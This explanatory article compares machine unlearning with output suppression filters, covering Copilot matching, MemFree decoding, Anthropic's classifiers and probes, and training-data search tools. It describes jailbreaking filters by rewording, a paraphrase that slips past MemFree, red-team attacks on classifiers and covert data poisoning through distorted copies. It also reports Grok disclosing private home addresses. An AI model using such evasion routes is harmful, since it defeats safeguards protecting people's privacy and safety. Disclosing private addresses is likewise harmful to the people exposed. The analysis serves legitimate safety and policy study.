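# Why AI developers block outputs instead of removing information from model weights

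## Two ways to stop a model from revealing something

A generative AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, produces text or images using patterns learned from a very large set of examples. Some of what it can produce is unwelcome, for instance a private person's address, the lyrics of a copyrighted song, or instructions for making a weapon. The developer can change the model so that it no longer holds the information, which researchers call machine unlearning. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model as it is and add a check that blocks the unwanted answer before it reaches the user.

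If ChatGPT gives strangers a woman's home address, she can use a form to ask OpenAI to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, she lists the personal details that appeared, links to the chats, explains why the details should be removed and proves her identity. OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. If it agrees with her, it prevents the details from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI does not explain how it does this, and its wording is consistent with either blocking the output or removing the information from the model's weights.

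People also make similar demands for reasons of privacy, copyright and safety. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by more than thirty computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, discusses all three. Privacy law, especially Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, lets people require companies to delete their personal data, with exceptions. Copyright holders object when a model reproduces their work, and the New York Times sued OpenAI partly over ChatGPT's output of its articles. Safety demands concern dangerous knowledge, such as information that could help a non-expert make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

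### How text becomes weights

The woman's address most likely entered the training data from the open web. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists publicly available internet material as one of its three main sources. Before training, OpenAI runs a tool that detects and masks personal details, but the company acknowledges that some may remain.

Training turns this text into weights, the numbers that determine what a model can produce. A program shows the model a passage, has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and compares those probabilities with the actual next word. It then adjusts the weights very slightly to make that word more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. OpenAI describes the result as an equation for the relationships among the words, and contrasts it with a database.

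A clerk can remove a customer's address from a table by deleting the customer's row. A model has no such row, because training on each passage changes many weights, and many passages affect the same weight. Bogen and colleagues therefore hold that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one training example in a model's weights.

The model may still contain the address, because models memorize some of their training text and can reproduce it nearly word for word. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, point to Google DeepMind researchers who used targeted prompts to extract verbatim training text from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's comparison fairly describes how a model stores information, but it does not mean that the model won't reveal a particular detail.

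### Changing the weights

In exact unlearning, the developer deletes every document that contains the address and trains a new model on the rest, so the deleted documents cannot have influenced the new weights. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a version called SISA, in which the developer splits the training data into portions, trains a model on each and combines their answers. Deleting a document then requires retraining only the model whose portion contained it. In both versions, this guarantee covers only the documents that the developer found. A model could still work out the address from other documents.

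Retraining a large model for each request is expensive, so approximate unlearning tries to get a similar result by modifying the existing model. *SoK*, a review of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the aim formally. If p\* is the distribution of answers the model would give after retraining without the unwanted data, and p_u is the distribution the modified model gives, the aim is to make the distance D(p_u, p\*) as small as possible. Developers seldom have p\* to compare with, since obtaining it would require the retraining they wanted to avoid, so the methods rely on proxies for it.

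The central method is gradient ascent, which amounts to running training in reverse. The developer collects a forget set, here the passages with the address, and adjusts the weights so that the real next words in those passages become less probable. Left to itself the procedure soon damages the model's other abilities. Many methods therefore add a retain set, examples whose effect the developer wants to keep, and minimize a combined loss:

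L = L_forget + λ L_retain

The first term falls as the model becomes worse at reproducing the forget set, the second stays low while the model remains good at reproducing the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The procedure doesn't prove that the new model matches a retrained one, so testers have to check by questioning it. Ren and colleagues doubt that the procedure removes much. They cite an experiment in which a model treated this way gave a false answer to a full question from the forget set, then gave the correct answer when the experimenters typed only part of the question.

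Refusal training also changes the weights, but it teaches the model to decline questions about the address without trying to remove the address itself. The developer trains the model further on examples that pair those questions with a reply such as "I don't know". The organizers of an unlearning workshop at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, made the same point about training on human feedback, a common way to teach models which answers people prefer. They said it suppresses the output, but a determined user can still extract the underlying knowledge.

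### Putting a filter around the model

A suppression filter runs outside the model and does not change its weights. It can block a user's question before it reaches the model or withhold the model's draft answer. For the woman's request, a developer could compare each draft with a stored copy of her address, or use a second, smaller model to detect home addresses in general.

Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer may have to keep a copy of the information to block it. They recall that Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate images to a tool so that it could find and take down other copies. Liu describes a similar problem with instructing a model not to mention an obscure person's address. The instruction has to contain the address, and the model may then repeat it.

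An output filter can catch an address that never came from the weights. ChatGPT sometimes searches the web before it answers, so it could find an address again even after its developer had carefully retrained it to remove that address. In December 2025, Harrison Dupré reported a small test of Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. Given the names of 33 people who were not public figures, Grok returned a correct current home address for ten. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined comparable requests and cited privacy. Sherman (2026) used the article in *Dear Chatbots* to urge chatbot companies to do better. Grok may well have collected the addresses from online databases, and if so, changing its weights would not have removed them. It is also unclear from the test whether the other three chatbots declined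 because of a filter or because of refusal training.

Researchers disagree about whether blocking counts as unlearning. Gray and Smith describe a strict definition, which covers only exact and approximate unlearning, and a wider one that also includes suppression. Ren and colleagues use the wider definition and even count methods that only add text to the user's prompt. Bogen and colleagues accept that the wider usage is now common but think suppression is arguably unrelated to unlearning. The strict definition is more useful for comparing the two approaches, because under the wider one a developer can "unlearn" the address by installing a filter, without changing any weights.

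### Why removal and suppression come apart

Bogen and colleagues base their paper, revised in October 2025, on the difference between removal and suppression. They use "removal" to mean eliminating the influence of chosen training data on the weights, and "suppression" to mean keeping chosen content out of the outputs. They argue that achieving either one does not guarantee the other.

If the developer only suppresses the address, it can stay in the weights and may surface when someone finds a wording that the safeguards miss. How much that matters depends on the complaint. A filter does little for someone who objects that a company trained on her data without consent, because her objection is to the training. The case for removal is stronger when a training set contains child sexual abuse material, and the paper allows that removal may then be necessary, though not sufficient.

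Removal alone can also fail. A model retrained without a certain phone number has still seen many others, and it may generate the missing one from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. If a user types in some facts about a person, the model can combine them with what it learned about similar people and infer an illness that no training document mentions. Bogen and colleagues also show a picture resembling Mickey Mouse from CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training set had no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, but it did include people's own photographs in which he appears.

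A developer could compensate for this by deleting more. To remove Spider-Man, they might delete everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue, but the model would then lose a lot of knowledge that nobody objected to. Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove for the same reason, because a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules.

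These arguments show only that a retrained model can still produce the unwanted content. Bogen and colleagues grant that removal may make this less likely, but they do not measure by how much. They also observe that in many cases suppression seems to be what the interested parties really care about. This fits the woman with the address fairly well, since she wants strangers not to get it and would probably not mind much which component of the system stops them.

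### What the experts reported in July 2025

On 17 July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, brought together academic experts and data protection regulators from around the world to discuss these methods. According to the summary Gray and Smith published that August, the group agreed that exact and approximate unlearning were mainly subjects of research and that developers were not yet routinely using either. Most developers relied on suppression instead. Gray and Smith attribute this to "perceived challenges", including data observability, possible harm to the model's performance, and cost.

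Data observability means whether the developer can find everything in the training data that conveys the address. People write an address in many ways, and some documents only imply it. Removing information may also hurt performance because, as the experts put it, information in a model is "tangled up". Unlearning facts about bioweapons may make a model worse at science in general, or even at writing essays. Retraining from scratch in response to many separate requests is too expensive to be practical, as is building classifiers at scale to search the data for each person or book.

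Liu suggested in 2024 that a company could save up requests to remove data and fulfill them together at its next yearly retraining. Experts at the roundtable doubted that companies would do this. Removing a large batch of data might degrade the new model, and as model families mature, developers may update an existing base model instead of training a new one.

"Suppression" in this finding covers more than filters. Gray and Smith include alignment methods among widely used suppression techniques, and mention further training that teaches a model not to output something it has learned. Developers in 2025 were therefore regularly changing weights but, on this account, were not routinely trying to remove particular information from the weights.

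The finding is based on the testimony of four academic researchers named in the summary: A. Feder Cooper of Stanford and Microsoft, Ken Ziyu Liu of Stanford, Weijia Shi of the University of Washington and Pratyush Maini of Carnegie Mellon. The summary is not a survey of developers, there is no count behind the word "most", and no company explains its own choice in it. The three reasons are what experts believed was holding developers back. Cooper and Liu also co-wrote the paper with Bogen, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker support than it looks. Still, the researchers were in a position to know, since Cooper had a post at Microsoft and the paper's other co-authors include Google DeepMind staff. Liu had also written in May 2024 that OpenAI seemed to be using guardrails, not unlearning, to prevent the reproduction of copyrighted text.

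The experts also disagreed about whether suppression is good enough. At least one objected that users can jailbreak filters by wording their requests to get past them, and argued that people should care about what a model stores whether or not the model routinely outputs it.

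## How suppression filters work and where they are used

The experts who met in July 2025 said suppression filters were the tool most developers were using. A filter can be a short list of banned strings or a second language model that reads the whole conversation. Developers install filters at several points between the user and the model.

### One request, from prompt to answer

An input filter checks a question before the model receives it. If a stranger asks a chatbot where the woman from the previous section lives and the filter flags the question, the model never receives it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks a request for the chemical formula of smallpox.

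A question that passes the input filter goes to the model, often with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for how the model should behave. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) quotes one from Microsoft's Bing Chat that told the model not to violate the copyrights of books, news articles or song lyrics. A system prompt isn't a filter, because it doesn't check whether the model obeys.

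The model then writes its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Chatbots often display the words as the model produces them, so an output filter has to judge an unfinished answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for its Claude models. The filter reads new tokens in batches, alongside the question, and blocks the rest of the answer if it flags a batch. By then the user may have read the beginning. Cutting off a long set of weapon instructions could still make them useless, but a home address takes up half a line and could appear in full before the filter flags it. A filter for addresses would therefore have to check each batch before the user sees it.

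The developer decides what happens after a filter flags something. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, can discard the flagged text, though one version delivers it anyway and logs the match. A chatbot can refuse to answer, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes the question to a less capable model.

Output filters also cover text that a chatbot looks up on the web. This matters for copyright because, according to Wei and colleagues, the New York Times is suing over both looked-up and memorized text.

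### Lists of names and strings

The simplest filter checks each answer for exact strings on a list, such as a person's address. In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain personal names. A filter with a list of names would behave this way, but users couldn't see what caused the interruptions.

A list like this takes little compute and behaves predictably, but it matches characters without identifying the person they refer to. A name on the list blocks answers about everyone who shares it, and an entry for "14 Mill Lane" misses "Mill Lane, no. 14" unless the developer added that version too.

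### Text matching in GitHub Copilot

To prevent a model from copying any of millions of documents, a developer can compare its answers with the documents themselves. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, can reproduce other people's work because its original model learned from billions of lines of public code. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added an option in June 2022 to block suggestions of 150 characters or more that match public code, even if the spacing differs.

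By August 2023, the filter compared each suggestion, now together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of public code on GitHub (GitHub, 2023). The figure was still about 150 characters in June 2026, when GitHub promised in its documentation that users who block matches will not see suggestions that match or nearly match public code, though it limited this to "most" Copilot products. Individual subscribers choose whether to allow or block matches, while people who use Copilot through an employer inherit the employer's choice.

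The check has to be fast enough not to interrupt typing, and GitHub has given its engineers 10 to 20 milliseconds for it. The filter can only find code in its index, which covers all public repositories (shared code folders) on GitHub but not private repositories or code published elsewhere. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the filter can miss newly published code and can match code that its owner has since deleted. Matches typically occur in less than one percent of suggestions.

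A match does not prove that the model copied anything. To check that matching works, GitHub advises users to start a function called "fizzBuzz", a standard beginner's exercise, and let Copilot finish it. Copilot will usually write the common solution, which many people have published. In GitHub's sample log, one suggestion matches code in two repositories, one with a licence that sets conditions on reuse and one with no licence that GitHub could identify. Nobody can tell from the log whether the model memorized either copy, but with blocking on, the filter would discard the suggestion either way.

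### MemFree decoding, token by token

Copilot checks a suggestion after the model has written it. MemFree decoding, which Ippolito and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes a similar check before every token. It leaves the weights alone and changes only which token the system picks from the model's ranking. Wei and colleagues describe it as a way to honour a copyright holder's request. The developer first splits each protected text into n-grams, overlapping runs of n tokens, and stores them in a blocklist B. The system then repeats four steps:

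1. The model ranks the possible next tokens, and the system picks a candidate w.
2. The system joins w to the last n − 1 tokens of the answer.
3. If the resulting n-gram is not in B, the system adds w to the answer and moves on.
4. If it is in B, the system takes the next token in the ranking and returns to step 2.

Suppose the protected text is "She lives at 14 Mill Lane", each word counts as one token and n is 4. The blocklist then contains "She lives at 14", "lives at 14 Mill" and "at 14 Mill Lane". If the model has written "She lives at" and ranks "14" first, the filter blocks "14" because it would complete a listed n-gram. The system uses the model's second choice instead, say "number". The model can then continue with "14 Mill Lane", because none of the new n-grams is on the list. The output, "She lives at number 14 Mill Lane", still reveals the address.

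A smaller n would prevent this. With n set to 3, the blocklist would include "14 Mill Lane", but it would also include "She lives at", and the model could no longer write those three words about anyone. Developers must therefore choose between missing reworded copies and interfering with ordinary phrases.

The harm from missing a paraphrase depends on the complaint. Copyright protects a news article's wording but not its facts, so Wei and colleagues want a model to keep stating, for example, that Barack Obama was the 44th president, even if that sentence appears in a protected article. A filter that catches only the wording suits this aim, although they found that MemFree reduces copying without stopping it completely. Such a filter doesn't protect the woman who wants to keep her address from strangers, because a paraphrase can still reveal it.

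Wei and colleagues also describe a less rigid method, reversed context-aware decoding (R-CAD). When a user enters a prompt x, the system searches the blocklist for the passage c that is closest to it in meaning. It then lowers the scores of the tokens that the passage would make likely, and draws the next token y from

softmax[(1 + α) logit(y | x) − α logit(y | c)]

Both terms also depend on the answer so far. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. R-CAD never forbids a phrase outright, so it can steer the model away from a protected passage before an exact match appears, but it slows down answers.

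### Classifiers with a score and a threshold

Matching can't cover instructions for a weapon, because they can be worded in endless ways, many of which may not appear in any document yet. For these, developers train a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to an unwanted category. The system acts when the score exceeds a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more legitimate requests.

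Anthropic's system is named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) explains that Anthropic uses these rules to generate artificial training examples, then adds a large amount of harmless text so that the classifiers learn what not to block. In this first version, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as it streamed.

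Some answers look harmless when a classifier checks them without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combined the two checks in January 2026, in a system that evaluates each answer together with its prompt. The system works in two stages so that the more compute-intensive classifier runs only on suspicious exchanges.

The first stage is a linear probe, a small formula that uses the model's own activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. The probe multiplies every activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

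p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, W and b for the numbers the probe learns in training, and σ for a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations. One odd word could produce a high score by accident, so the researchers average the raw scores over 16 tokens in training and use a running average afterwards.

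The probe has to give a score at every token, but its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half on that shared paragraph. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues multiply each token's share of the training error by a weight:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

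In this formula, z_t is the averaged raw score at token t, the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening paragraph low without a penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because in use a single high score would cut off a legitimate answer.

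When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model. It then combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The probe and the second classifier work better together than either does alone. They tend to make different mistakes because the probe reads activations and the second classifier reads text. The probe's threshold can also be fairly low, since a false alarm there only triggers a second check. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which it scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. However, the paper also describes the system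 as the one guarding Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic also had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, looking for a single trick that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In roughly 198,000 attempts, they found one trick that worked on more than five questions and none that worked on all eight. Attackers had found 13 such tricks in 695,000 attempts against the older design, a rate that would produce three or four in 198,000 attempts. The result is encouraging, but it rests on a difference of only two or three tricks and comes from Anthropic's own staff. It also provides little evidence about filters for addresses or lyrics.

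OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a two-stage filter. Two OpenAI documents from 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, describe a quick classifier that checks for sensitive topics, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute and runs only when the first finds such a topic.

A classifier, like a list of addresses, requires the developer to handle the unwanted material. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for Spider-Man would probably have to be trained on pictures of Spider-Man.

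### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied on classifiers when it released its most capable model to the public in June 2026. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When a question to Fable 5 touches on certain subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* lists those subjects as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions and that some of the questions would be harmless.

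Reports differ on whether users know about the switch. Jacobs wrote in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that it happens silently. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that users receive a message, and iTnews' account is more consistent with that report. When the filter is wrong, the switch does less harm than a refusal because a biology student with an innocent question still gets an answer.

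Fable 5 launched with two further safeguards that have no counterpart in unlearning. One is a classifier meant to detect people who collect large numbers of answers to train a competing model. iTnews also described a covert measure that makes the model less useful to anyone identified as building a rival frontier AI, without a switch or a notice. In both cases the individual answers may be unobjectionable, and Anthropic's concern is what the user does with them, which removing information from the weights would not address. The covert measure also shows a drawback of filtering, since users can't easily tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

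Jacobs quotes Diane Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, explaining the design to Wired: "Out of all the different approaches, this emerged as the most viable". Penn called it the best way to let users get the most out of Fable 5, and acknowledged that it was not perfect for every use. Her explanation is closer to first-hand evidence than the roundtable's because she speaks for a developer about its own product. But she doesn't list the alternatives, so it is unclear whether Anthropic considered unlearning and rejected it.

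### Changing a filter after release

The roundtable's three reasons for blocking are all difficulties with unlearning. Filters also have their own advantages. One advantage is that a developer can update them without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as a benefit of written rules. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution, generate new examples and train a new classifier without altering Claude's weights.

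Developers often discover a problem only after training. Wei and colleagues imagine a company that buys a licence to train on Reddit posts. Some of the posts may contain text copied from a book, and the company can't trace the origin of every post. It may learn of the copying only when the book's publisher complains. It can then add the book to a text-matching filter's blocklist without changing the model.

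Withdrawing a filter is just as easy. If a developer blocks an address and later finds that it belongs to a business that wants customers to find it, the developer can delete one entry from a list. After unlearning, the developer would have to train the model on the address again or go back to a saved copy of the old weights, which would lack every improvement made since. Anthropic used the same flexibility to release Fable 5 sooner. It set the safeguards cautiously at first and promised to reduce the number of false alarms after the launch.

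The work needed to change a filter depends on its type. Editing a list takes minutes, whereas a new classifier needs new training data and testing. A probe relies on the activations of one model, so Anthropic can't simply move the probe for Sonnet 4.5 to a different model.

Filters are also easy to leave out. A filter protects only the products in which the developer has installed it, whereas removed information stays out of every product that uses the new weights. In February 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* that the agent, a version of Copilot that works on programming tasks in the background, would not follow a customer's instruction to block matches with public code. It would deliver the code and put a link to the original in its log. GitHub's documentation from August 2026 still mentioned products without blocking. Someone who asks a company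 to suppress her address therefore depends on the company to add the filter to each new product and keep it there.

### Different safeguards for different customers

A developer can also give some customers fewer filters than others. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other fields where the same knowledge can help or harm. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and that only certain US organizations could use it at launch.

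These organizations want some of the knowledge that Anthropic keeps from the public. Anthropic had given an earlier preview of Mythos to about 150 organizations, and Jacobs reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. An attacker could use the same ability to break in. If Anthropic had removed the knowledge from the weights, these defenders would have lost it too.

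With filters, Anthropic maintains one set of weights and uses access rules to decide who gets which safeguards. It could in principle have made two models, one with the knowledge and one without, but it would then have had to remove the knowledge from the public model, test both, and repeat the work for every new version. The single-model approach depends on keeping the weights private and vetting customers carefully, because anyone who gets into the Mythos programme under false pretences also gets the looser safeguards.

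Selective access is less useful for privacy and copyright. A company has little reason to sell some customers a version that reveals the woman's address, and a publisher who objects to copying will probably object no matter who the customer is. But some people have a legitimate need for dangerous knowledge, so being able to vary the safeguards is a strong reason to block that knowledge instead of removing it.

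### Claims of unlearning in products

Since the roundtable that Gray and Smith summarized, some companies have made promises that sound like unlearning. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, published on the music-industry site Hypebot in August 2026, Houghton wrote that AI developers were telling hesitant musicians they could always take their songs out of a model later. He doesn't name a company, identify a model from which anyone has removed a song, or describe a test of the result. His article is evidence that developers make this promise to musicians, but it doesn't establish whether any music company uses unlearning in a product.

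Most of the article reports the doubts of Chris Castle, who runs MusicTechPolicy and has started collecting research on unlearning. He considers the promise practically fiction. Castle and Houghton both want musicians to insist on consent and payment before training, so they have an interest in showing that later removal doesn't work. Castle's advice on contracts is still sound. He warns that a promise to remove works from future training does not prove that an existing model no longer retains them.

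A company could keep such a promise by leaving a song out of the data for its next model while continuing to sell the current one unchanged. This would be exact unlearning for the next model if the company found every copy of the song and did not build on the old weights. The word "unlearning" can also cover weaker measures such as output filters, which Houghton counts among the developments in audio unlearning that musicians should follow. A musician who receives this promise should ask whether the company will change the model that already contains the song, and how it will test the result.

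## Finding the data that would have to be removed

Before developers can remove a song or an address from a model, they have to find the documents it came from. Exact unlearning needs a list of documents to delete, and approximate unlearning needs a forget set. The difficulty of this search was the first of the three reasons for blocking outputs given at the July 2025 roundtable.

Gray and Smith distinguish observable information from latent information. Observable information appears explicitly in the training data, so a developer can in principle find and delete it. Latent information isn't stated in any document, but a model can infer it from several. In their example, a dataset contains the sentences "Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday" and "John's house is in Washington, DC". Neither sentence alone places Lucy in Washington, but together they imply that she will be there on Saturday.

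A developer could prevent this inference by deleting either sentence, but would first have to notice that it depends on both. A search for Lucy's name would not return the sentence about John's house, and nothing in that sentence looks like private information about her. If dozens of other pages also mention John's city, deleting one page would not prevent the inference. Gray and Smith also count abstract concepts such as truth and personhood as latent information, and nobody could list all the documents from which a model learns those.

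Some dangerous knowledge appears in the training data itself, and some is latent, such as toxic molecules that a model could derive from high-school chemistry. Bogen and colleagues think a developer may be able to delete items that are harmful in themselves, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus.

### One address among trillions of words

A request to hide information about a person is easier for a search engine company to handle than for the developer of a language model. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports that Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its results, 84% of them from private individuals. The person identifies a page, and the company weakens the link in its index between that page and her. The developer of a language model has no such link and has to search the training data.

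Training data are seldom sorted by person. Bogen and colleagues observe that deletion laws tend to have a well-defined target, such as everything linked to one user's account, but training sets have no such boundaries. The developer might start by searching for the woman's name, but that would return text about everyone who shares the name and miss a neighbour's blog post that mentions only the house.

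The developer could search for the address instead, but would have to try every way of writing it, including abbreviations such as "14 Mill Ln". Some matches will be wrong, since more than one town may have a Mill Lane. A person or a program would then have to work out from the surrounding text which house each page refers to.

The developer also has to find copies of the page. One website may have republished it with a new heading, and a forum user may have quoted half of it and misspelled the street. A search for the original passage would miss both. With photographs, the developer has to decide what counts as a match. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete pictures of someone should cover only those showing that person alone, or also family photographs and pictures with the person in the background.

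A classifier can find passages that a list of strings would miss. The roundtable's experts thought a developer could train one to find every chunk of text from the first Harry Potter book, above some chosen length, in a training set. They did not consider this especially difficult for one book, but thought it less feasible for every book or every copyrighted text. There may be only a few documents about a private person, which would give the developer little material for training a classifier.

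### What search tools can find

Searching for exact strings has become much easier. The usual method is to build an index in advance, called a suffix array, which lists every character position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the positions where "14 Mill Lane" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. A computer can find them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it has to search, without reading the whole text.

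Such indexes used to be too large for web-scale data, with some 29 times the size of the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the size to 44% of the text. Their index stores a compressed version of the text and only every 32nd position, then works out the missing positions during a search. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three snapshots of the web from early 2025, in 50 days on one machine. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, a public web archive of about 1,000 terabytes, would take 19 hours on 1,500 machines.

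Once the index exists, searches take seconds. Xu and colleagues could count occurrences of a string of up to ten characters in less than half a second, and of a 1,000-character string in 8 to 25 seconds on two of their collections. A developer with an index like this could check a hundred spellings of the woman's address in minutes, so the roundtable's first reason is no longer very convincing for exact strings. But the developer still has to think of the spellings and decide which matches refer to her.

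The same index can help with partial copies. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether questions from well-known AI tests had leaked onto the web, where models might learn the answers in training. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character fragments and calculated

η = (fragments found in the web text) / (all fragments of the question)

Xu and colleagues called a question "dirty" if η was at least 80%, and "suspicious" if it was at least 20% but below 80%. They found contamination of up to 40% in one reading test, SQuAD. A developer could use the same score to look for a lightly edited news article. It would be less useful for an address, which is usually shorter than 50 characters. A high score also doesn't show that any one document contains the whole text, since the fragments may come from different documents. Xu and colleagues suggest that their tool could help find and remove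 sensitive text, but leave that for future work.

Complaints usually start with a chatbot's answer, and the developer needs to find which documents could have taught the chatbot to give it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that starts this search from the answer. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data. The data for the institute's largest model at the time contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

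OLMoTrace first finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. Many of these are common phrases, so the tool estimates how likely each passage would be if its tokens occurred independently:

P(passage) = p(w₁) × p(w₂) × … × p(w_k)

Here p(w) is the frequency of token w in the training data, and k is the number of tokens in the passage. Long passages with rare words get the lowest values. The tool keeps the passages with the lowest values, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each passage. It then ranks the documents by how closely their subject matches the conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, where answers averaged 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

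OLMoTrace falls short of what unlearning requires. When more than ten documents contain a passage, it shows a random ten, but a developer who wants to delete the passage needs all of them. The underlying index could supply the rest, but many would be irrelevant. When a human expert rated the relevance of documents found by an early version of the tool on a scale from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43.

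Liu, Blanton and colleagues also warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. Influence functions, an older technique, estimate how much each training example affected an answer, but the team considers them to require far too much computation for trillions of tokens. A cautious developer would therefore have to delete every match, including documents that did not affect the answer. The search also requires the full training data, which most AI companies keep private, so the woman could not check whether a developer had found everything.

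Changed words still make sources hard to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. The researchers compared it with another search method, HST, by how close to the top of the results each put the true source. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it fell 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points behind. Longer snippets contain more renamed items, and each one interrupts the match, leaving only short fragments that many documents share. A song lyric with a few altered words in every line would probably cause the same difficulty.

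### Passages that came back after deletion

Finding every exact copy may not be enough. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by retraining models from scratch. Lead author Ken Ziyu Liu was one of the four researchers at the roundtable and is not the Liu who led the work on OLMoTrace.

The team trained language models of four sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights reproduced 151,598 passages this way. The team deleted the recorded passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest, which is exact unlearning by the strictest standard.

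Deleting only exact copies of the 50-token passages removed about 0.05% of the training data, and the new models could still complete as many as 40% of the deleted passages word for word. The team then tried stricter filters, which deleted any stretch of text that shared a run of n tokens with one of the passages. With n set to 5, the new models completed only about 1% of the deleted passages, but the filter removed about 31% of the training data.

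To find out why so many passages came back, Liu and colleagues picked a few at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one. Many of the surviving passages came from websites that fill in a template. A genealogy site, for example, repeats the same questions about each family's origin and coat of arms, changing only the surname. After the page about the McSweeneys is deleted, a model can still learn the rest of the text from the page about the Ragsdales. Under the strictest filter, the surviving passages were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team saw no sign that a model had creatively reinvented a passage.

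These percentages refer to passages the original models had already memorized, and repetitive text is probably overrepresented among those. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for memorized passages in a different model and found especially many software licences and other boilerplate. An address that appears in one document, with no near-copies, would be less likely to come back this way. A single request would also cause a much smaller loss than 31%, because the filter was matching over 100,000 passages at once.

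The same team then showed that a model can learn a text from copies that an exact search would miss. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including a New York Times excerpt and a social-media post, and created up to 2,000 distorted copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens with random ones, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. They then trained existing models further on these copies. Even a model with only half a billion weights learned to complete the social-media post exactly after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random.

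The team made these distortions deliberately, and ordinary web pages would not contain them at this density. But excerpts and careless transcriptions also alter a text while preserving much of it. Someone could also use the method to get a text into a model undetected. A developer who searched for the original would find no match and wrongly conclude that the training data did not contain it.

### Where to stop deleting

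Liu and colleagues' two extremes illustrate the tradeoff a developer faces. A narrow deletion removes almost no data but leaves much of the unwanted text in place, while a broad one removes nearly all of that text along with a lot of data that nobody objected to. Search tools can't determine how much to delete, because that depends on what the deletion is supposed to achieve.

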